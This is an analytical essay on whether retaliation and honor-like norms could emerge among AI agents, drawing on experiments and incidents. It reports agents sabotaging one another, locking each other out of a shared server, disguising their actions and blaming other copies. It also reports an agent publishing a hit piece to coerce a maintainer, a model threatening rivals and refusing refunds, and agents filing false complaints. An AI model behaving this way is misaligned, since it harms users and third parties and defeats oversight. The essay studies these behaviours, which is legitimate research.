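Training is the most direct way AI agents could come to retaliate. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to raise its score, and Hammond and colleagues regard this as the strongest selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Whether it favors agents that retaliate depends on what the score covers. If each training episode contains a single raid, the agent scores better by yielding, because it has no later raid to prevent. Training would reward a reputation for retaliating only if an episode included many encounters with agents that remember earlier ones.

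Training that rewards agents for finishing ahead of others could favor retaliation even when it builds no reputation. Suppose the owner's score in the raid game is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals. Retaliating lowers the owner's payoff by 4 and the raider's by 25. With six or fewer rivals, the raider's loss lowers their average by more than 4, so retaliating raises the owner's score at once, even after the last raid and even if nobody hears about it. An agent trained this way would be disposed to retaliate, but its standing would not depend on being known for it, so the result would be closer to spite than to honor.

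How much of this training takes place is unclear. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, finds public evidence only of training in which agents learn to work under another agent's direction. He expects more complex forms as developers prepare agents for larger tasks, and warns that competitive training might lead to conflict and exploitative strategies.

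Selection can continue after training. Users keep the agents that perform well for them and drop the others, much as one herder copies a more successful neighbor. Agents or their developers can also copy prompts and memories that worked, which spreads new behavior without retraining a model. Hammond and colleagues note that this can change behavior even faster than training does. A shift that takes a human population decades might take agents days. But a user who loses a business partner or ends up in court because of an avenger will probably replace the agent, and the lost goods belonged to the user, not the agent. Selection by users would favor avengers only where their reputation saved users more than their fights lost.

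Some users might deliberately choose an agent that will retaliate. A herder who threatens revenge has to be angry or ashamed enough to carry it out, but an agent can follow an instruction that its owner cannot withdraw in time. Hammond and colleagues observe that some threats may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an agent. They compare this with the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a system also removes the chance to call off a mistaken attack.

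Finally, agents may not start out as yielders. Models learn from human writing, and Hammond and colleagues list vengefulness among the human tendencies that could carry over and make conflicts worse. The starting mix would matter most where recognition is low and avengers can last only if they start out common.

### Copies and designers

Human populations change one person at a time, but many AI agents can run on the same model. If one model runs 45% of the agents in a market, its developer can push the share of avengers above the 40% threshold with a single update and bring it back below with another. The need for a critical mass probably keeps many small groups of human avengers from spreading, but it is a much weaker barrier for AI agents.

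Copies can also share a reputation. Once raiders learn how one copy responds, they can predict the others, provided they can tell which model an agent runs on. If a hundred copies each meet a raider in the same period, they lose 1,000 in total by yielding, but only 14 by retaliating if news of the first fight reaches every other raider in time. Copies also have less need than a human family to shame reluctant members into taking part, because they tend to act alike.

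However, mistakes do more harm when agents act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of a software project the same name. If one copy mistakes a routine file change for sabotage, others that see the same change may well do so too. The harm from mistaken retaliation would then come all at once, and an average loss per period would understate the danger.

A designer can also alter an agent's disposition directly, which no one can do to a herder. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), researchers set an agent's vengefulness with a score out of seven in its prompt. Anderson reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, often threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to particular parts of Claude's training, and the behavior disappeared in a later model trained without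 them.

Developers' ability to remove a disposition to retaliate is a strong reason to doubt that honor norms would persist among agents as they did among southern settlers. But a developer would have to notice the disposition and want to remove it. If customers preferred agents that others were afraid to rob, competition between developers might favor the same disposition that competition between agents had produced.

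### Locks, deposits and escrow

Access controls may be the easiest substitute for retaliation, because goods that are hard to steal, such as grain, need less of a threat to protect them. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly and allow an agent to do only what its task requires. Some protocols also require the holder to prove that a credential belongs to it, which makes a stolen one much harder to use. Many of the necessary standards already exist, but NIST finds that people skip them because giving an agent a permanent key is quicker.

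Escrow protects both sides of a bargain. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, a client pays for a task in advance and an agent submits its work. An evaluator then decides whether the payment goes to the agent or back to the client. Neither side can simply take the other's goods, but both depend on the evaluator being honest. Escrow does not protect against thieves who never agreed to a bargain, such as cattle raiders.

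Agents can also put down deposits that they forfeit if they cheat. Gatta and colleagues study when such deposits are necessary, given that an agent can steal what clients entrust to it and then return under a new name. Suppose an agent could steal 60 of the 100 entrusted to it, would earn a fee of 10 for doing the job honestly, and would lose 5 setting itself up again. It would then gain 55 by stealing and 10 by working honestly. A deposit of 45 would make the two gains equal, ignoring the effort of doing the job well and the future business that a good reputation brings.

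A good reputation can make matters worse in this model. An agent that handles only 10 could steal 6, lose 5 by starting again and end up with 1, the same as its fee. As its reputation grows, clients entrust it with more, which increases both its future income and the amount it could steal. Deposits help, but they tie up money that honest agents could use elsewhere.

Agents can easily avoid each other where they have many partners to choose from, since a program may need less than a second to change supplier. Avoidance does not help two agents that have to share a server or a set of files. Agents therefore have the fewest alternatives to retaliation where they cannot leave, what they share has no effective lock, and no administrator responds. These conditions could arise in parts of an open network or in a company that neglects its own systems.

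### Agent identity at the end of 2026

ERC-8004, a public reputation system for AI agents, went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and then spread to other blockchains. It has one registry for identities, one for client feedback and a planned one for independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 identity and feedback event on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They counted 173,473 registrations, but most were placeholders. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

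The feedback was even less useful. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts, probably run by the same person or group. Without their reviews, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. The median fee for a transaction that could inflate or ruin a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the others. If a user averages all the ratings, one extreme entry can lower the most-reviewed agent's score from 99.9 to zero.

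Xiong and colleagues found that common labels in the feedback concerned trust, reliability, quality and risk, which are closer to image scoring than to honor. But reviewers can write any label they like, so they could also record which agents retaliate. Identities in this system are tokens that their owners can transfer, so an agent that yields could buy the identity of one feared for retaliating, much as a person who is bluffing might wear a knife.

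Governments and standards bodies are working on a different kind of identity that links each agent to someone responsible for it. NIST began a standards initiative for AI agents in February (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*) and published ten design principles on October 27. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle.

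Public services are at a similar stage. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes a November assessment by Marie Eichholtzer, a World Bank specialist, of whether these services could check an agent's authority. She rated the ability to identify the person who approves an action as strong, the ability to establish whom an agent acts for as partial, and proof that someone may represent a company as weak. Systems for confirming that an agent has permission for a particular action remained "to be built". *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that existing work has not fully solved how to link a user, the agent's code and responsibility for the agent's actions.

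A lasting name with no accountable owner behind it would raise only recognition, which helps avengers. A link to an owner would also raise enforcement, because a court or platform would have someone to penalize. Gatta and colleagues note that ERC-8004 provides only the lasting name, and the fake reviews suggest that other agents learn little even from that. Recognition between strangers on these blockchains is therefore probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.7, which makes it hard for a few avengers to spread. If engineers fixed the reviews without adding accountable owners, avengers could spread more easily.

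## What AI agents have done where nobody enforces rules

In the last two years, researchers have watched AI agents sabotage one another on a shared machine, punish one another in games and hand their strategies down to successors. Some of this looks like revenge. Four marks would distinguish an honor-like disposition from things that merely resemble it:

1. *Retaliating at a loss.* The agent strikes back even when this loses it more than it can recover.
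2. *Answering slights.* It also responds to insults that take nothing from it.
3. *Minding the audience.* It retaliates more readily when others will hear of it.
4. *Spreading because it pays.* The disposition becomes more common because agents that have it do better.

AI agents can retaliate for reasons other than honor. An agent may hit back to recover stolen goods. One that reacts only when something blocks its work may just be trying to finish it. One that is equally vengeful in private could be spiteful, or could be imitating angry people in its training data. And if a developer wrote the vengefulness into a prompt, it did not arise through selection.

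Humans don't always show all four marks either. In the Michigan hallway experiment, insulted students were about as aggressive without witnesses as with them. An agent's failure to show one mark is therefore weak evidence against an honor-like disposition, especially if the experiment gave the agent no chance to show that mark.

### Three copies and one server

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each copy worked from its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for every model, for four hours each time. Anthropic had seen similar behavior in real use.

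Copies of every model tested soon began to sabotage the other copies' work while protecting their own, and the sabotage grew more aggressive. Some copies locked the others out of the server. Some hid what they were doing or made it look as if another copy had done it.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. A run ended by force if one copy shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a solution. Some runs never settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Copies that made peace often apologized in writing, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Some Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language made the program run best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them.

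The copies escalated without building a reputation. A copy that locked out its rivals could finish its task, so it benefited from force immediately and did not have to accept a loss to deter anyone later. Each run also started with new copies, so no future opponent would learn who had fought back. The disguises are the clearest difference from cultures of honor, because an avenger wants everyone to know that he retaliated.

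Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they failed to consider what the other copies were trying to do. Copies made truces when they realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. If Anthropic is right, the fights began with a mistake about intentions that better information could correct, as when a herder blames his neighbor for a cow that wandered off. A fight over a deliberate insult involves no such mistake, because the target has understood the insult correctly.

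The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs one copy had already won by force before it restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that models which are better at carrying out plans can also take forceful action faster. A human victim on an open network might not be offered a truce, or might be offered one only after the damage had spread.

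It is also unclear how much the apologies mean. *From Apology to Action* (2026) points out that earlier studies do not establish whether language-model agents cooperate after they apologize, and that other work has found gaps between what agents promise and what they do. The copies in Anthropic's truces did clean up their code, which is better evidence than the apology, but none of them faced the same rivals in a second dispute.

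### The maintainer who rejected an agent's code

A case outside the laboratory involved something closer to a slight. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on February 12. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as a 1,100-word attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

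Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He takes this as good evidence that the agent was running on its own. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The operator's usual messages were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent then published an apology but left the attack online.

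The agent took its character from a text file that it could edit. The file included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. These instructions resemble a code of honor, although the file also included an instruction not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added or whether the agent had changed it. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it.

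The attack looks like an answer to a slight, because the rejection took nothing the agent already had and the attack was public. But the agent was still trying to get Shambaugh to accept its code, and a blog post took almost no effort to write. The case therefore shows little about whether an agent would retaliate at a real loss to itself. The agent also would not have lost much standing by keeping quiet. Shambaugh describes it on The Shamblog as untraceable, editable and easy to duplicate, so no reputation, good or bad, would stay attached to it for long.

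How the line got into the file matters more for the spread of such dispositions. If the operator wrote it, the operator is like a herder who buys a fierce dog. If the agent wrote it, perhaps after its early visits to Moltbook, a site where agents post, then a rule against backing down entered its standing instructions without anyone deciding that it should. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Neither version involves selection by payoff. The account stopped being active on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

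### Do agents pay back a wrong?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a multi-round game in which players contribute tokens to a common project and can then punish one another. When punishment became possible, people in the original human study contributed about 12 tokens more in the last round. Language-model agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less, depending on model size.

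Humans in such games sometimes punish generous players, and a common explanation is revenge for punishment they received earlier. The agents also punished generous players, but apparently not for revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was close to zero, between −0.13 and +0.12. Agents tended to punish the most conspicuous contributor at the start, before anyone had wronged them. This measure would miss an agent that waited two rounds to take revenge, but it shows no sign of the quick retaliation that ethnographers describe among herders.

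An agent did retaliate in a different game. In an experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a quantity, and choosing more lowers the other's profit. In round 6, the experimenters made the opponent raise its quantity sharply, to 5.625. The agent responded with 5, although about 4.69 would have earned it the most profit. If both profits follow the same formula, choosing 5 instead of 4.69 lowered the agent's own profit by about 0.1 and the opponent's by about 1.8.

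The agent gave up a little profit to hurt the opponent more, a very small case of retaliation at a loss, though it may just have preferred a round number. In round 7 the opponent cut its quantity to 2.5, and the agent immediately returned to a cooperative 3.75. This is tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies what the other side did last. An avenger in the raid game would still retaliate after the last raid, whereas these agents dropped their restraint as the end of the game approached and did what was profitable. In the last round, one chose exactly the most profitable quantity.

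*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) gives some evidence on how reputation affects agents that try to survive in a shared environment and can attack one another. When the agents had a memory of one another's reputations, 32% survived, compared with 26% without it. When they were also allowed to lie, the figures were 47% and 40%. The memory barely changed the amount of fighting, with more than 300 attacks per run either way.

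Memory need not reduce the number of attacks, even if a reputation for fighting back deters attackers. In the raid game, raiders who recognize avengers can rob yielders instead. It would be more useful to know whether the agents redirected their attacks in this way, but one cannot tell from the total number of attacks.

Even less research has looked at how AI agents respond to slights that take nothing from them. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), eight language models chose among four ways of dividing points between themselves and a peer. Each model could choose again after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and it chose a third time after seeing what the peer had done. A model that gave up points to shrink a rival's lead would be showing something like envy. But falling behind in points isn't an insult, since the peer had not challenged the model and nobody was watching its reaction.

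### Passing a norm to the next generation

The games described so far measure how agents behave but have no process that could make one kind of agent more common. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) added one. The models it tested are long out of date, so its figures are only of historical interest, but its design is close to what a test of the herding account would need.

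Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each. In every round, half of them could give units to a partner, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a giver could gain only if other agents rewarded the gift. The giver saw how generous its partner had recently been, how generous that partner's previous partner had been, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the experiment continued this way for 10 generations.

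Generosity grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population that starts below some threshold of generosity is bound to become selfish, much as the avengers in the raid game need a critical mass when recognition is low. Five runs are too few to locate such a threshold, or even to be confident that one exists.

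In a second version, an agent could also punish its partner by giving up some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. The punishment counts below are calculated from the size of the experiment, about 7,200 encounters per model.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Approximate number | Average wealth compared with no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | 1,030 | Much lower |
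| GPT-4o | 1.65% | 120 | Little change |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | 4 | Higher |

The society that punished most became poorer, while Claude's became richer even though its agents punished only about four times in all. The possibility of punishment may have kept them generous, just as a feared family may rarely have to fight. But Claude's results varied so much between runs that luck could explain much of the difference.

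Even the Gemini agents engaged only in third-party punishment. No agent met the same partner twice, so an agent that punished was responding to how its partner had treated others, and a victim could never strike back at the agent that had wronged it. The process Vallinder and Hughes built could have spread a disposition to retaliate, but their game gave agents no chance to act on it.

Dissanayake, De Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, assigned punishing strategies to agents directly. Eight agents shared simulated restaurant meals in two groups, each splitting its bill, so anyone could order an expensive dish at the others' expense. The strategies came from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's older model, in which reluctant cooperators cheat until someone punishes them, and moralists punish both cheats and those who fail to punish cheats. After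 eating, the agents compared results and could switch to a more successful strategy.

When Dissanayake and colleagues let the language model decide how severely to punish, the reluctant cooperators took over by the second round of imitation. The researchers suggest that the model chose penalties too mild to make cheating unprofitable. When they set heavier penalties, the whole population moved to cooperative strategies. Revenge in the raid game also has to be severe enough to deter. But this is a preliminary study of eight agents, and the researchers assigned the agents their willingness to punish.

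Agents can also pass on a disposition by arguing for it. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents voted each round on whether to cooperate with another team. The researchers had trained one agent on arguments for cooperation and left the other four unmodified. The trained agent raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When it could only announce its vote, without giving reasons, the rate was 38%.

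The agents switched because they were persuaded, not through selection based on cooperators' higher earnings. This still matters for the herding account, because an agent could presumably argue for revenge too. Hsing and colleagues' results can't show whether that would work as well, because they deliberately removed retaliatory reasoning from the training data.

### When punishing pays

*Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) studied simpler agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. These agents could punish their own partners or someone else's, choose whom to deal with, and see others' reputations. Punishing one's own partner made cooperation more common when punishing a cheat left the punisher better off overall. It worked better still when agents could also choose partners by reputation. Punishing other agents'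 partners led to more cooperation, but populations whose agents punished only their own partners earned the most in total.

The condition about being better off matters because an agent that profits from punishing doesn't need a settled disposition to do it. The first mark is therefore missing.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also discuss unjust punishment, the punishment of agents that cooperated. An agent that competes for partners can gain by damaging a rival's reputation. Ye and Steinhardt also watched misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement systems and gain at their competitors' expense. The researchers' sturdier systems resisted such exploitation in three simulated environments and penalized real violations at about the same cost as the simpler systems, or less.

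These agents were not defending themselves, which shows that agents willing to inflict penalties may be attacking for gain rather than retaliating. Some men in human honor cultures also pick fights to improve their own standing, but they usually want people to know about it. An agent that files a false complaint against a competitor gains more if nobody notices.

### Gossip instead of revenge

Agents can warn others about a cheat instead of hurting it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents again decide whether to give something to a partner they will not meet again, and the partner then posts a public message about what happened. Cooperation can last if the game has no fixed end and agents care enough about the future. If giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 5, the next round has to count for at least a fifth as much as the present one. If agents know which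 round is last, cooperation fails in that round and then in each earlier one, as deterrence does in the raid game.

The simulated agents mostly behaved as the theory predicts. When one agent never gave anything, the others gave it less and less as bad reports spread. In another test, two cheats praised each other and spread false complaints about honest agents. With most of the language models, the honest agents still did better than the cheats, because they compared reports and discounted the false ones.

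This result supports avoidance as a less burdensome alternative to retaliation, which counts against the premise that agents would have nothing better than revenge. The support is limited because the agents could only give or withhold. They could not steal from one another or strike back, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred avoidance or retaliation.

An earlier draft of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also reports that models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to cooperate only when it was in their interest, while ordinary chat models sometimes cooperated when it harmed them and cheated when cooperation would have benefited them. Reasoning models may therefore be peaceful where avoidance works and vengeful where a reputation for retaliation is their only protection.

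*CoopEval* (2026) proves that no agent gains by being the first to cheat if every agent can see the others' records and stops cooperating for good once anyone has cheated. The proof doesn't require carrying out that threat to be worthwhile, so the threat may not be credible. The result for gossip is stronger because it requires each agent's response to be worthwhile when the agent makes it. An honor-like disposition would make the threat in *CoopEval* credible, but none of the agents in these studies has been shown to have one.

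### What no study has tested

No published study appears to have given AI agents goods that others can steal, a lasting reputation for how they respond to theft, no authority to appeal to, and a process that makes successful dispositions more common. Anthropic's copies had something to fight over but no reputation. Vallinder and Hughes's experiment had selection and reputation but no theft. The agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* could attack and remember, but the results cover survival and attacks within a run, not whether agents that fought back became more common.

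Nobody has directly tested how AI agents respond to insults either. A simple test could copy the Michigan experiments. One agent insults another without taking anything from it, and the target can give up some of its own resources to hurt the insulter. In half the runs, other agents that might later rob the target can see its response. An agent that retaliated more when watched would be responding to its audience, while one that retaliated just as often in private would look more like the insulted students.

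To test whether a disposition to retaliate spreads among agents, researchers could adapt Vallinder and Hughes's design by letting agents raid one another. They would vary how often a raider can see how its target responded to earlier raids, since this recognition decides whether a few avengers can spread in the raid game. The experiment would need more than 12 agents, because five avengers among 12 already exceed the 40% threshold, and a population could cross it by chance in a single generation. It should also let agents refuse to deal with known raiders. If retaliation disappeared once they could, avoidance would be the better explanation of how agents protect themselves.

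A positive result would still be hard to interpret. Vallinder and Hughes warn that some games may appear often in a model's training data, which certainly also includes accounts of vendettas, duels and the evolution of cooperation. An agent that took revenge might have learned that revenge pays in the experiment, or it might be imitating those accounts. Researchers could test this by changing the payoffs so that revenge no longer pays, keeping the story the same, and checking whether vengeful agents become rarer over the following generations.
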